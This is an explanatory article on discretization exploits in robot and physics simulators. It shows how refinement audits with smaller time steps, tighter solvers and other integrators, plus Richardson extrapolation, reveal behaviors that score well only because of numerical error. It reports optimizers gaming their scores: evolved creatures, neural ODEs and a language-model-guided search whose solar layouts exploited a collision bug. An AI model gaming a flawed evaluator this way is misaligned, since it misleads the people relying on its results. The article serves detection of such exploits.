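# Testing simulated behaviors at smaller time steps to expose discretization exploits

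## What is a discretization exploit, and why re-run it with smaller steps?

A physics simulator predicts motion by advancing a virtual world in many short time steps. Engineers use simulators to test robots before building them, and optimization programs use them to score thousands of candidate designs and controllers. Because each step has a finite length, the predicted motion always differs somewhat from what the simulator's equations imply. A discretization exploit is a behavior that owes its high score to this difference, or to a calculation within a step that stopped too early. A refinement audit tests for such exploits by re-running the optimizer's behavior, unchanged, with smaller steps, tighter tolerances or a different rule for advancing time, and checking whether the result holds.

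### How a simulator advances in steps

The state of a simulated world is a list of numbers, mostly positions and velocities. The equations of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x, t)$, give the rate at which each number changes, but for most systems of interest nobody can solve them exactly. Instead, the simulator repeatedly advances the state by a small interval of time $h$, called the time step. The rule that computes the next state from the current one is called the integrator.

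The simplest integrator is Euler's method, which Witkin and Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, write as

$$x(t+h) = x(t) + h\,f(x(t), t).$$

The program calculates the rate of change at the start of the step and updates the state as if that rate stayed constant until the end. For example, it calculates a car's position one second from now by adding its current speed times one second to its current position, which is right only if the car's speed stays constant during that second.

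The exact answer is an infinite sum, the Taylor series $x + h\dot{x} + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\ddot{x} + \dots$, and Euler's method keeps the first two terms. The dropped terms make up the truncation error, the difference between one numerical step and the exact solution over the same interval. For small $h$ the largest dropped term is the $h^2$ term, so halving the step cuts the error of each step to about a quarter. Covering the same time then takes twice as many steps, so the accumulated error falls only by about half. Better integrators evaluate the rate of change several times per step to cancel more terms. The widely used fourth-order Runge-Kutta method has an error per step proportional to $h^5$.

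These errors can all accumulate in the same direction. Witkin and Baraff give the example of a point that should travel around a circle forever. Each Euler step follows the tangent and lands on a slightly larger circle, so the point spirals outward. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring traces the same kind of circle when its position is plotted against its suitably scaled velocity, and a larger circle means more energy. A short calculation shows that each Euler step multiplies the energy by $1 + (h\omega)^2$, where $\omega$ is the spring's frequency in radians per second. With about 63 steps per bounce, the weight gains 87 percent in energy over one bounce. Halving the step reduces the gain to 37 percent, and halving it again reduces it to 17 percent. The equations of motion contain no source for this energy. The error is also worse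 for faster motion, since at a fixed small step, doubling the frequency roughly quadruples the energy added per second.

Many robot simulators use a variant called semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the bodies. For the weight on the spring, this change of order stops the steady gain in energy if the step is small enough. This is one reason to vary the integrator as well as the step size in an audit.

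Witkin and Baraff note that Euler's method can, in theory, come arbitrarily close to the exact solution if the step size $h$ is small enough. Convergence means that the results settle on a limit as $h$ goes to zero, and consistency means that the numerical scheme approaches the stated continuous equations. Textbook integrators on smooth problems have both properties, but a simulator can have one without the other. Suppose a programmer calms a jittery simulation by multiplying every velocity by 0.99 at each step. After one second, a coasting body keeps about 37 percent of its speed with steps of 0.01 seconds, but only about 0.004 percent with steps of 0.001 seconds. The results converge to a limit in which nothing coasts at all, which is not the solution to the equations the programmer set out to solve.

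The time step is also distinct from the control period, the interval between the controller's decisions. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* gives a basic loop for that open-source robot simulator in which the two are equal, because the user's program sets the controls before every step. But a walking robot's controller might choose new motor commands every 20 milliseconds while the simulator takes ten steps of 2 milliseconds in between. An auditor who halves the time step should then let the simulator take twenty steps per decision, which keeps the control period at 20 milliseconds. If the auditor halves both intervals, the controller also makes decisions twice as often, and the auditor cannot tell which change altered the score.

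### Three sources of error

Step size is only one source of error in a simulated motion. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide each step of a robot simulator into detecting collisions, computing contact forces and integrating. Integration causes truncation error. Computing the contact forces adds a separate error, because the force at one foot of a robot depends on the forces at all the others and the simulator has to solve for them together. Many physics engines do this with projected Gauss-Seidel, an iterative method that makes repeated sweeps through the contacts, correcting each force based on the others. Part of its appeal is that it can be stopped early. The solver tolerance is the error at which the calculation stops, and any remaining error affects the motion. According to *Computation*, part of the documentation for MuJoCo, a simulator popular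 in machine-learning research, ten sweeps give a practically perfect answer for typical robot models. Some problems are much harder, though, and an optimizer isn't limited to typical models.

Model error is the difference between the simulator's equations and the real world. Real friction has no preferred direction, so the possible friction forces at a contact fill a round cone. Some simulators replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid because the resulting problem is easier to solve, and Le Lidec and colleagues show that this biases friction toward the pyramid's corners. Reducing $h$ does not remove this bias, because it only brings the simulation closer to the exact solution of the pyramid model.

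The three sources overlap, since a smaller time step can also shrink an error that comes from the contact model. In another common simplification of contact that Le Lidec and colleagues examine, a sliding object floats slightly above the surface supporting it. The gap is $h\mu v$, the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. At a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of one meter per second, the gap is 5 millimeters with a 10-millisecond step and 0.5 millimeters with a 1-millisecond step.

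### Why optimizers find errors that ordinary use misses

Developers check a simulator on the motions they expect. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2012) tested VoxCAD, their soft-body simulator, on beams clamped at one end. For a thin beam under a small load, it predicted a deflection of 0.822 millimeters, against 0.823 from the exact formula. This close match gives no information about how accurately VoxCAD simulates a small soft body hitting the floor at speed.

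An optimizer tests many candidates and keeps the highest scorers. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) used VoxCAD to evolve soft robots, with 35 runs per experimental condition. Each run had a population of 30 over 1,000 generations, for a total of about a million robots per condition. If simulation errors raise some scores and lower others, selection favors the raised ones, so a simulator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the winner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual organisms, notes that evolution sometimes amplifies even minor flaws in the simulated physics.

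Software testers get a similar effect on purpose by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. The fuzzing study *PHYFU* (2023) found an error in one of the contact methods of Brax, a simulator built for training learned controllers. The method modeled contact only at the end of each time step, although two bodies can touch at any moment during the step. A user who wanted to train agents in Brax had independently found the same error.

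Optimizers other than evolutionary algorithms can also find such exploits. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that lay out solar panels in three dimensions, and scored each layout by its simulated energy yield over one day. Some of the best-scoring layouts consisted of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimeter across. The gaps between them were so small that the simulator's check for obstacles failed, and light passed through solid panels. This error came from how the simulator handled space, so shortening the six-minute steps in which it moved the sun would not have removed the exploit. An auditor has to refine the discretization that the behavior depends on.

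### Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots

The two best-known cases that do involve the time step both come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. When Sims selected for swimming, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate integration errors when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The errors gave them what Lehman and colleagues call "free energy", which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The weight on the spring suggests why twitching worked, since the energy that Euler's method adds grows steeply with frequency, although a jointed swimmer in a viscous fluid is much more complicated.

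Creatures that Sims selected for jumping used a different flaw. They knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. It is much less clear that a smaller step would have fixed this flaw. Lehman and colleagues don't explain the repairs, writing only that the exploits "were patched". Sims's finished system used an error-controlled Runge-Kutta integrator, which adjusts the step size to keep its estimated error below a chosen limit. It is unclear whether the twitching swimmers prompted the change.

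The second case comes from the soft robots of Cheney and colleagues. These were built from small cubic cells, or voxels, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, and each robot was scored on the distance it covered in ten cycles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by estimating how small a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them smaller steps. Evolution therefore produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated with large steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upward to correct the impossible position. This added energy that did not come from the muscles, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. In response, Cheney's team increased the damping on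 contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration.

Hiller and Lipson's description of VoxCAD does not quite match this account. Their simulator takes the longest stable step, which depends not on the number of cells but on the highest natural frequency of any bond between two voxels, $\sqrt{k/m}$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the bond and $m$ the lighter of the two masses. Perhaps the evolution experiments used a modified rule, or the anecdote is simplified. In either version the body determines the step, which made the exploit possible because evolution could make the simulation coarser by selecting for a different body. Hiller and Lipson also kept the floor as soft as the voxels that touched it, because a stiffer floor would have required smaller steps, and they accepted that this "allows significant floor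 penetration in some cases". Some of the sinking was therefore part of the model and would have remained at any step size.

### What a smaller step should change

In Lehman and colleagues' account of the two exploits, nobody re-runs a winning creature at a smaller time step to see whether it still moves. Cheney's team changed the step calculation, but to fix the problem after they already knew about it.

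A re-run with smaller steps would still have been informative, because an exploit can be hard to recognize by eye. Cheney and colleagues report a gait they call the Jitter, in which a long body moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down. On video, this could look much like a robot vibrating on corrective forces from the floor. The two get their energy from different sources, so changing the step size would help tell them apart.

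The reasoning can be put in one line. If the simulator converges, then for small steps the score of a fixed behavior is roughly

$$S(h) \approx S_0 + C\,h^p,$$

where $S_0$ is the score in the limit, $C\,h^p$ is the contribution of step error, and $p$ is the rate at which that contribution fades, which an auditor can estimate from several runs as the observed order. For a swimmer that paddles, nearly all of the score should be in $S_0$. Its speed may change a little when the step first shrinks, and then it should stay put. For a swimmer that lives on integration error, most of the score is in the second term and drains away as $h$ falls, just as the spurious energy of the weight on the spring went from 87 to 37 to 17 percent.

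The decline could be even steeper for a vibrating robot. A cell falling at speed $v$ can travel up to $hv$ into the floor before the simulator detects the contact. If the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$, the energy wrongly added per landing is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}k(hv)^2$, so halving the step cuts this limit to a quarter. The auditor would have to set the step manually for this test, because the simulator would otherwise keep choosing a large step for such a small body. A robot that exploited the softness of the floor or pyramid-shaped friction would keep its advantage at every step size.

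## How is a refinement audit run, step by step?

In a refinement audit, the auditor freezes a behavior, decides in advance what counts as a pass, tightens the contact solver, runs the behavior with steps of $h$, $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$, and then changes the integrator. Most of the formulas for interpreting the results come from engineers who simulate air and water flow. They usually refine a grid in space, but the formulas also work for time steps, according to the NPARC Alliance's NASA-hosted tutorial, *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*.

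### Freezing the behavior and the pass rule

Freezing a behavior means saving everything the optimizer set, such as the shape of a body or the weights of a neural network, together with the starting state and the simulator settings that produced the original score. Learning has to be off during the audit, and so does any rule that adjusts the time step automatically, like the one in the soft-robot experiments of Cheney and colleagues. Re-running the whole optimization at a smaller step may produce a different behavior that also scores high, which would not show whether the original one was an exploit.

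The auditor should choose the outcome score and the pass rule before seeing any results, because with four scores it is easy to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. For a walking robot, the rule might be that the distance covered at the smallest time step, minus the estimated numerical error, must exceed the distance covered by the best conventional gait. The fluid-dynamics procedures explain how to estimate the error, but how much error is acceptable depends on the use.

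Scores that add up a whole run, such as the distance a robot covers in ten seconds, are easier to audit than readings at one place or moment, such as the position of its left foot after seven seconds. *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) reports that local quantities, such as the pressure at one point in a flow, settle much more slowly under refinement than global ones. In an example from the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*, the observed order should have been between one and two, but it ranged from 0.012 to 8.47 across 22 points in a single flow. The average was 1.49, which is within the expected range.

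### What must stay fixed

Programs measure many durations in steps rather than seconds, so halving the step also halves those durations unless the auditor adjusts the step counts. The most important is the control period, the time between a policy's decisions. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) notes that a simulator's time step is often used to approximate a differential equation, while on a real robot cameras deliver a fixed number of frames per second and motors cannot respond instantly. The control period therefore depends on the robot and its task. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning* (2024) varies it separately, training policies to steer a robot over every part of an area with a decision every 500 milliseconds, then running them at other intervals. Longer intervals limit short-term control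 because each action lasts longer, but shorter ones require more good decisions in a row.

Sensors should take readings at the same simulated times in every run, with the same delays in milliseconds. A delay of two steps lasts 4 milliseconds when the step $h$ is 2 milliseconds, but 0.5 milliseconds at $h/8$. If a program estimates speed by subtracting the last two positions, the time between those positions also has to stay the same, or the policy receives a differently smoothed signal.

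If the simulator draws random numbers at every step, halving the step doubles the number of draws, so the robot encounters different noise even with the same random seed. The strength of the noise can also change. If each step applies an independent random force of fixed typical size, halving the step halves the variance of the total push over one second, because the pushes are shorter and cancel out more. The simplest fix is to draw the random numbers once per control period and hold them until the next.

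Masses, friction coefficients and stiffnesses keep their original values, but some simulators define physical parameters per step. Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran into this problem when comparing five physics engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. Bullet's built-in hinge damping roughly sets the fraction of velocity kept from one step to the next, so they replaced it with a damping torque in ordinary physical units. If an auditor left the original setting unchanged, the joints would become more sluggish each time the time step was halved, just as they would if every velocity were multiplied by 0.99 at each step.

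### Tightening the solver first

The formulas below assume that the step size is the only important source of numerical error, so the auditor has to make sure the contact solver's iteration error is small before changing the step size. The Journal of Fluids Engineering recommends an iteration error at least ten times smaller than the discretization error. Roy's encyclopedia entry on checking numerical accuracy, *Verification*, gives a factor of about a hundred for the strictest tests.

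If the auditor skips this stage, the two errors are hard to tell apart. Simulators commonly start each contact calculation from the forces of the previous step. With smaller steps, those forces are usually a better first guess, so a solver that stops early often becomes more accurate as $h$ shrinks. An exploit of the solver would then look like an exploit of the time step.

Roy describes a practical way to choose the tolerance, using a simulation of fluid flowing through a packed bed of spheres. The engineers wanted to calculate the pressure gradient with an iteration error of 0.01 percent. They ran the solver until the residuals, which measure how far the equations are from being satisfied, had fallen to $10^{-7}$ of their initial size, and treated that result as exact. They then compared earlier iterations with it and found that reducing the residuals to about $10^{-6}$ of their initial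 size would have been enough. For a robot, the auditor can keep the original time step and tighten the tolerance tenfold at a time until the outcome score stops changing noticeably.

A tighter tolerance does nothing if the solver reaches its iteration limit first. Le Lidec and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations per step, but projected Gauss-Seidel and similar solvers still failed to converge when a cube weighing a metric ton rested on a one-gram cube. Projected Gauss-Seidel also occasionally failed to converge in a more ordinary task, a four-legged robot walking over bumpy, slippery ground. The auditor should raise the limit when tightening the tolerance, log the residual, and try a different solver if the residual stays high. If the score drops sharply at this stage, with the time step unchanged, the behavior depended on the solver's incomplete convergence.

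Le Lidec and colleagues also varied the tolerance and the time step independently to measure the effect of each. They tested the time step on a cube dragged across a plane. The cube's contact points should never change, which keeps a larger step from also affecting collision detection. Auditors rarely have a case that isolates the time step this well, but they can still change one setting at a time.

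### Halving the step and changing the integrator

The run at $h$ should reproduce the original score. If it doesn't, the auditor has to find what changed in the setup before going on. The four runs from $h$ to $h/8$ together take about fifteen times as much computing as the original simulation. The auditor doesn't have to halve the step each time. The Journal of Fluids Engineering asks for a ratio above 1.3 between successive step sizes, a value based on experience, and the NPARC Alliance accepts 1.1. With smaller ratios, other errors can hide the differences between runs. Halving is also convenient because the new steps still fit evenly into the control period if the old ones did.

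No single step size is small enough for every simulation. *CENIC* (2025), which presents an integrator for robots in contact with objects, lists object size, contact stiffness, control frequency and geometric resolution among the factors that determine the right step size. The audit therefore starts from the step size the optimizer used and checks whether the behavior changes at smaller ones.

An extra run with a step larger than $h$ takes little compute and can show whether a behavior depends on the step size. In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (2022), Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues tested neural networks that predict motion at many step sizes, above and below the one used in training. An ordinary integrator becomes more accurate as the step shrinks, but some of the networks were accurate at the training step and much worse on both sides of it. A behavior whose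 score peaks sharply at the optimizer's step is suspect for a similar reason. The larger step may also make the simulation unstable, as happened to two of the engines that Erez and colleagues tested on a grasping hand.

Steps can also be too small. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* warns that under extreme refinement, accumulated rounding can replace truncation as the main source of error. If the scores start to fluctuate at the smallest steps, the auditor can repeat the runs in double instead of single precision.

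The last step is to run the same frozen behavior with a different integrator, for example fourth-order Runge-Kutta instead of semi-implicit Euler. Both approximate the same equations, so their results should converge as the time step shrinks. This is a demanding test for smooth motion. Erez and colleagues found that Runge-Kutta conserved the energy of a floating humanoid and a swinging chain better by orders of magnitude, but that this advantage disappeared once contacts were involved. If a behavior involves many contacts, agreement between the two integrators is weak evidence that it is real, because both runs can contain the same contact errors. An error-controlled integrator designed for contact, such as *CENIC*, offers a more independent comparison.

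### Replaying the actions or re-running the policy

In an open-loop replay, the auditor records the motor commands of the original run and applies them at the same simulated times, whatever the robot does. In a closed-loop re-run, the frozen policy computes new commands from its observations of the new simulation. The two methods are the same for a robot without sensors, such as the soft robots of Cheney and colleagues.

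An open-loop replay uses identical inputs, so any difference in the motion comes from the simulator. But the robot can't correct small deviations, and these grow quickly in chaotic motion, so a walker with a sound gait may still fall over after a few seconds.

Erez and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing short pieces of motion. They first simulate the whole motion with a step of 1/64 millisecond, as a reference. They then restart from points along this reference with a larger step, run briefly, and measure how far the bodies end up from their reference positions. They average over ten such pieces and repeat the test at steps of up to 32 milliseconds. An auditor can use the same method to find when a coarse simulation departs from a fine one. If a jumping robot's deviations cluster at takeoff, for example, the false energy probably enters there.

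A closed-loop re-run tests whether the policy still earns its score, which is usually what the auditor wants to know. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (2017) gives a simple example in which simulated agents learn to put out fires. Some policies were trained in a simulator with fixed time steps, then run in an event-driven one, which jumps from event to event. Those trained with steps longer than one second did worse there. The long steps had rounded up the time each agent spent at a fire, so the agents had learned to act as if every attempt would succeed. Policies trained with steps shorter than one second did as well as those trained in the event-driven simulator.

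Feedback can also hide a difference in the physics. Erez and colleagues cite a study of SIMBICON, a walking controller so robust that the choice among four physics engines made little difference. A policy might even switch to legitimate behavior when an exploit stops working and still get the same score. The auditor should therefore base the verdict on closed-loop runs and use short open-loop replays to find the cause. If the replays agree but the closed-loop score collapses, a likely reason is that the policy's observations or timing changed along with the time step.

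### Estimating the limit and its uncertainty

The formulas start from the earlier approximation $S(h) \approx S_0 + C\,h^p$. Let $S_1$ be the score at the smallest step, $S_2$ the score at a step $r$ times larger, and $S_3$ the score at a step $r$ times larger again. Subtracting the scores removes the unknown limit $S_0$:

$$S_2 - S_1 \approx C\,h^p\,(r^p - 1), \qquad S_3 - S_2 \approx r^p\,C\,h^p\,(r^p - 1),$$

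where $h$ is now the smallest step. Dividing one difference by the other leaves $r^p$, which gives the observed order:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{S_3 - S_2}{S_2 - S_1}\right)}{\ln r}.$$

If each halving of the time step changes the score half as much as the previous halving did, the observed order is one, and if it changes the score a quarter as much, the order is two. The auditor compares the observed order with the formal order, which is the rate theory predicts for the integrator. For smooth motion, the formal order is one for Euler's method and four for fourth-order Runge-Kutta. All the engines that Erez and colleagues compared use first-order Euler steps in their standard contact methods.

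Richardson extrapolation then estimates the limit itself. Lewis Fry Richardson introduced it in 1910, in a paper that calculated the stresses in a masonry dam. The formula is

$$S_0 \approx S_1 + \frac{S_1 - S_2}{r^p - 1}.$$

When each run halves the time step, the correction for a first-order method is as large as the difference between the last two runs, and for a fourth-order method it is a fifteenth of that difference.

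This estimate is itself uncertain, so engineers put an error band around $S_1$. Patrick Roache proposed the usual one, the grid convergence index, in *Perspective*. The half-width of the band is

$$U = F_s\,\frac{|S_2 - S_1|}{r^p - 1},$$

often divided by $S_1$ to give a percentage. $F_s$ is a safety factor. The raw difference between two runs would be a poor measure of error, because, as the NPARC Alliance points out, anyone can make it small by choosing a refinement ratio close to one.

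Roache's safety factor is 3 when only two runs are available. The auditor then has to use the formal order for $p$, because calculating an observed order takes at least three runs. With three or more runs and an observed order near the formal one, the factor is 1.25. Phillips and Roy describe a stricter rule by Oberkampf and Roy for second-order methods. Under this rule, the factor is 1.25 only when the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2. Otherwise, the factor is 3 and $p$ is limited to the range from 0.5 to the formal order.

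The formulas apply only in the asymptotic range, where steps are small enough that the $h^p$ term outweighs all the higher powers of $h$. They also assume that iteration and rounding errors are negligible. Roy calls the asymptotic range extremely difficult to reach in complex applications. Sudden jumps in the solution also lower the order that theory predicts.

The NPARC Alliance recommends a check for the asymptotic range that passes whenever the two finest results are close. In its worked example, three successively finer grids give values of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the pressure recovery of an engine inlet. The observed order is 1.79, the extrapolated value is 0.9713, and the index for the finest grid is 0.103 percent. The check is to divide the index for the two coarser grids by $r^p$ times the index for the two finer ones, which gives 1.002, close to the ideal value of 1. But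 $p$ comes from the same three results, so the ratio simplifies to $S_1/S_2$, or 0.97050 divided by 0.96854. A fourth run provides a real check, because it gives a second observed order to compare with the first.

If the scores alternately rise and fall as the step shrinks, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. If the differences grow instead, the order comes out negative, which means the results are diverging. *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018), a short guide based on the journal's method, gives no index in either case. For alternating scores, it mentions Eça and Hoekstra's proposal to use three times the largest difference between any two runs as the uncertainty band. This is a cautious fallback for an audit, since few marginal behaviors would pass with so wide a band.

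### A worked example

The weight on a frictionless spring is a good test case because the exact answer is known. In units that make its frequency one radian per second, the equations are $\dot{x} = v$ and $\dot{v} = -x$. One explicit Euler step changes $x$ to $x + hv$ and $v$ to $v - hx$. The sum of the squares, which is proportional to the energy, therefore grows by the factor given earlier:

$$(x + hv)^2 + (v - hx)^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + v^2).$$

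After ten seconds, or $10/h$ steps, the simulator has multiplied the energy by $(1 + h^2)^{10/h}$. The correct factor is 1. Suppose an optimizer searches for mechanisms that gain energy, scores each by its final energy divided by its initial energy, and uses a step of 0.1 seconds. The auditor would get these results:

| Step (s) | Energy ratio | Change from previous run | Observed order | First-order extrapolation |
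|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.705 | | | |
| 0.05 | 1.648 | 1.057 | | 0.591 |
| 0.025 | 1.284 | 0.364 | 1.54 | 0.920 |
| 0.0125 | 1.133 | 0.151 | 1.27 | 0.982 |

At the original step, the weight appears to gain 170 percent in energy. At one-eighth of that step, the gain is 13 percent, and extrapolating to a step of zero gives an energy slightly below the starting value. The whole gain therefore comes from step error, so the auditor has found an exploit. If the mechanism had a real source of energy, the extrapolated energy would be clearly above the starting value.

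The extrapolation gives 0.982 instead of 1 because the steps are not yet small enough. For small steps, the energy ratio is approximately $e^{10h} = 1 + 10h + 50h^2 + \dots$. At a step of 0.1, the $h^2$ term is half as large as the $h$ term, which pushes the observed order above one. As the step shrinks, the order approaches its formal value. A fifth run, at 0.00625 seconds, would give an order of 1.14 and an extrapolated ratio of 0.996.

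If the auditor stopped after three runs and used the observed order of 1.54 with a safety factor of 1.25, the error band would be 1.284 ± 0.239. Its lower end is 1.045, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the weight gains energy. Xing and Stern note in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation* (2010) that the index gives unreasonably small uncertainties when the observed order exceeds the formal order. Roache's own remedy is to cap the observed order $p$ at the formal order, which widens the band to ± 0.455, enough to include the correct value. Since 1.54 is far from 1, a safety factor of 3 would be even more prudent.

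Two step sizes would not have been enough, because the runs at 0.1 and 0.05 show that the score is falling but not where it will stop. Assuming first-order convergence gives a limit of 0.591, as if the weight lost 41 percent of its energy. Assuming second-order convergence gives 1.295, which looks like a real gain of 30 percent. Knowing that Euler's method is first-order would not help much, since these steps are too large for the formula to be accurate. The auditor can see this only after the third run, when the calculated order is 1.54 instead of one. The fourth run shows the order moving toward one. Two runs can also agree by accident. The Journal of Fluids Engineering warns that a difference very close to zero may be a sign of oscillating results, and only rarely means that the exact solution has been reached.

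In this example, changing the integrator would have exposed the exploit in a single run. At the original step of 0.1 seconds, semi-implicit Euler keeps the energy within about 5 percent of its starting value, and fourth-order Runge-Kutta loses only about a millionth of it. The result is this clear because the weight never touches anything.

### When the outcome is yes or no

Some outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether an object stayed in a robot's hand. The auditor cannot compute an order of convergence from these, but can look for the range of time steps over which the outcome stays the same. Erez and colleagues did this with a simulated arm and hand that gripped a capsule and swung it around. For each physics engine, they recorded the largest step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end. It was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, which they developed, 2 milliseconds in PhysX, a quarter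 of a millisecond in ODE and 1/32 of a millisecond in Bullet. They tested only steps that differed by factors of two, so each value is accurate only to within a factor of two.

All four engines held the capsule when the time steps were small enough. Erez and colleagues conclude from this that the engines' physics models do predict a successful grasp, and that the failures at larger steps were numerical. An optimizer using ODE with a one-millisecond step would have rejected this grasp. A refinement audit would not recover it, because the auditor re-runs only the solutions the optimizer selected.

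A winning behavior should succeed at $h$ and at every smaller step. Success at $h$ followed by failure at all three smaller steps points to an exploit. If success and failure alternate, the behavior is probably close to the boundary between them, and a few more runs of the same kind are unlikely to show whether it is an exploit.

It is often better to measure how close the behavior came to failing. Suppose a hand drops an object once it slips more than 9.5 millimeters. The object slips 4 millimeters at time step $h$, then 7, 8.5 and 9.25 millimeters at $h/2$, $h/4$ and $h/8$. All four runs succeed. But each increase in slip is half the previous one, so the observed order is one and the extrapolated slip is 10 millimeters, which means the hand would drop the object at small enough steps.

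If no such margin is available, the auditor can repeat the test from, for example, 100 slightly different starting positions and compare success rates. A rate of 90 percent from 100 trials has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so an order computed from small changes in the rate would be meaningless. Using the same 100 starting positions at every step size makes the comparison more precise, because the auditor can count the trials whose outcome changed. If 30 successes become failures and 2 failures become successes, the smaller step has clearly hurt the behavior. If five trials change in each direction, they were more likely just close to the line between success and failure.

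## Do optimized systems really adapt to the step size they were trained on?

The twitching swimmers and vibrating soft robots are anecdotes, and the published accounts include no re-runs at smaller steps. Controlled evidence comes from neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), machine-learning models that researchers have trained at one step size and tested at others. Models trained with coarse steps and a simple integrator often adapt to the training step and fail at smaller ones. The adaptation can be too small to notice when the training steps are finer or the integrator is more accurate.

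### Networks trained through a solver

In a physics simulator, an engineer writes the equations of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x, t)$. In a neural ODE, a neural network replaces $f$. The network takes the current state and outputs a rate of change, and an ordinary integrator computes the motion from these rates. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the integrator's results and the data. Because the training loss usually depends only on the integrator's final state, the network can output wrong rates as long as the integrator's errors compensate for them.

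With Euler's method, each step adds $h$ times the network's output to the current state. *DiffEqFlux.jl* (2019), which introduces a software library for these models, notes that this is equivalent to a residual network, an image-recognition design in which each layer adds a correction to its input. A residual network has a fixed number of layers, but a differential equation should give nearly the same answer with any sufficiently accurate solver. Researchers can therefore run a refinement audit on a trained neural ODE by freezing the network and changing the solver.

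Some neural ODEs predict the motion of a physical system. Others are part of a classifier, where time is artificial and the equation moves data points until a simple final layer can separate the classes.

### Classifiers that depend on coarse steps

Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *ResNet After All?*, trained classifiers at many step sizes. In their simplest example, the data form three concentric rings, and the inner and outer rings belong to the same class. Exact solutions of an equation that does not change over time never cross, so the inner points cannot move through an unbroken ring around them. With a step of 1/2, the integrator covers the whole time interval in two straight jumps, and the paths can cross. The trained classifier relied on these crossings to separate the classes, and it could no longer do so when Ott and colleagues ran it with a step of 1/4. Cheney's robots similarly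 benefited when their cells sank into the floor between steps.

An earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), used data from a real differential equation, which describes a particle sliding with friction through a landscape with three valleys. The classifier had to predict where the particle would stop. A model trained with a step of 1/256 produced smooth paths and kept its accuracy at smaller steps. A model trained with a step of 1/8 produced crossing paths, and its accuracy dropped sharply at smaller steps. The true equation draws particles toward a resting point in each valley, but the trained model just pushed the classes into different regions. Many different equations can classify the same data well, so high accuracy did not mean that the network had learned the true one.

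Ott and colleagues ran their main experiments on the rings, versions of the rings in up to 900 dimensions, and two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each model at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its training step size. They tested the Euler-trained models with Euler's method, the midpoint method (a second-order integrator) and fourth-order Runge-Kutta, but the Runge-Kutta-trained models only with Runge-Kutta.

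When the training and test solvers were the same, accuracy showed no clear dependence on the step size, so an ordinary test on new data would not have revealed which models had adapted to their step size. When the test solver was more accurate, models trained at coarse steps lost accuracy, while those trained below a critical step size showed no clear change. Ott and colleagues plot the losses without giving percentages, and describe them as sharp or significant.

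For models trained with Euler's method, the critical step was between about 1/64 and 1/128 of the time interval for the two-dimensional rings, and between about 1/16 and 1/32 for CIFAR-10. Solvers that adjust their own steps had the same problem when their error tolerance was too loose. The only exception was MNIST with a high-order solver.

Systems can adapt to the step size even when paths do not cross. Ott and colleagues also constructed an equation that swirls four points outward from the corners of a square. Opposite corners belong to the same class, so no straight line can separate the classes at the start. With an Euler step of about 0.003, the points end up where a straight line can separate them, but with a step ten times smaller they do not. The larger step is coarse for an equation that rotates points this fast. Its small errors accumulate in a consistent direction, so a classifier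 can learn to rely on them.

Testing at only one extra step size can also mislead, which is another reason to run an audit at several. In another constructed example, the paths from one set of starting points do not cross with a step of 1, cross with a step of 1/2, and no longer cross with a step of 1/32.

### Checking a finer solver during training

Ott and colleagues also turned this test into a check that runs during training. Every 50 iterations, the program classifies one batch twice, once with the training solver and once with a more accurate test solver, such as midpoint instead of Euler. If the two accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points, the program halves the training step. Otherwise, it tries a step 10 percent longer and keeps it only if the accuracy at that step is also within 10 points of the test solver's. The program also shortens the test solver's step if necessary,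 so that its estimated error is about fifty times smaller than the training solver's.

On CIFAR-10, this procedure reached 55.0 percent accuracy with an average of 21.9 network evaluations per training iteration. A search over fixed step sizes had reached 54.7 percent and placed the critical value between 17 and 33 evaluations. Both accuracies are low because Ott and colleagues deliberately used a simple network. On the rings, the procedure reached 98.9 percent and the search reached 98.7 percent.

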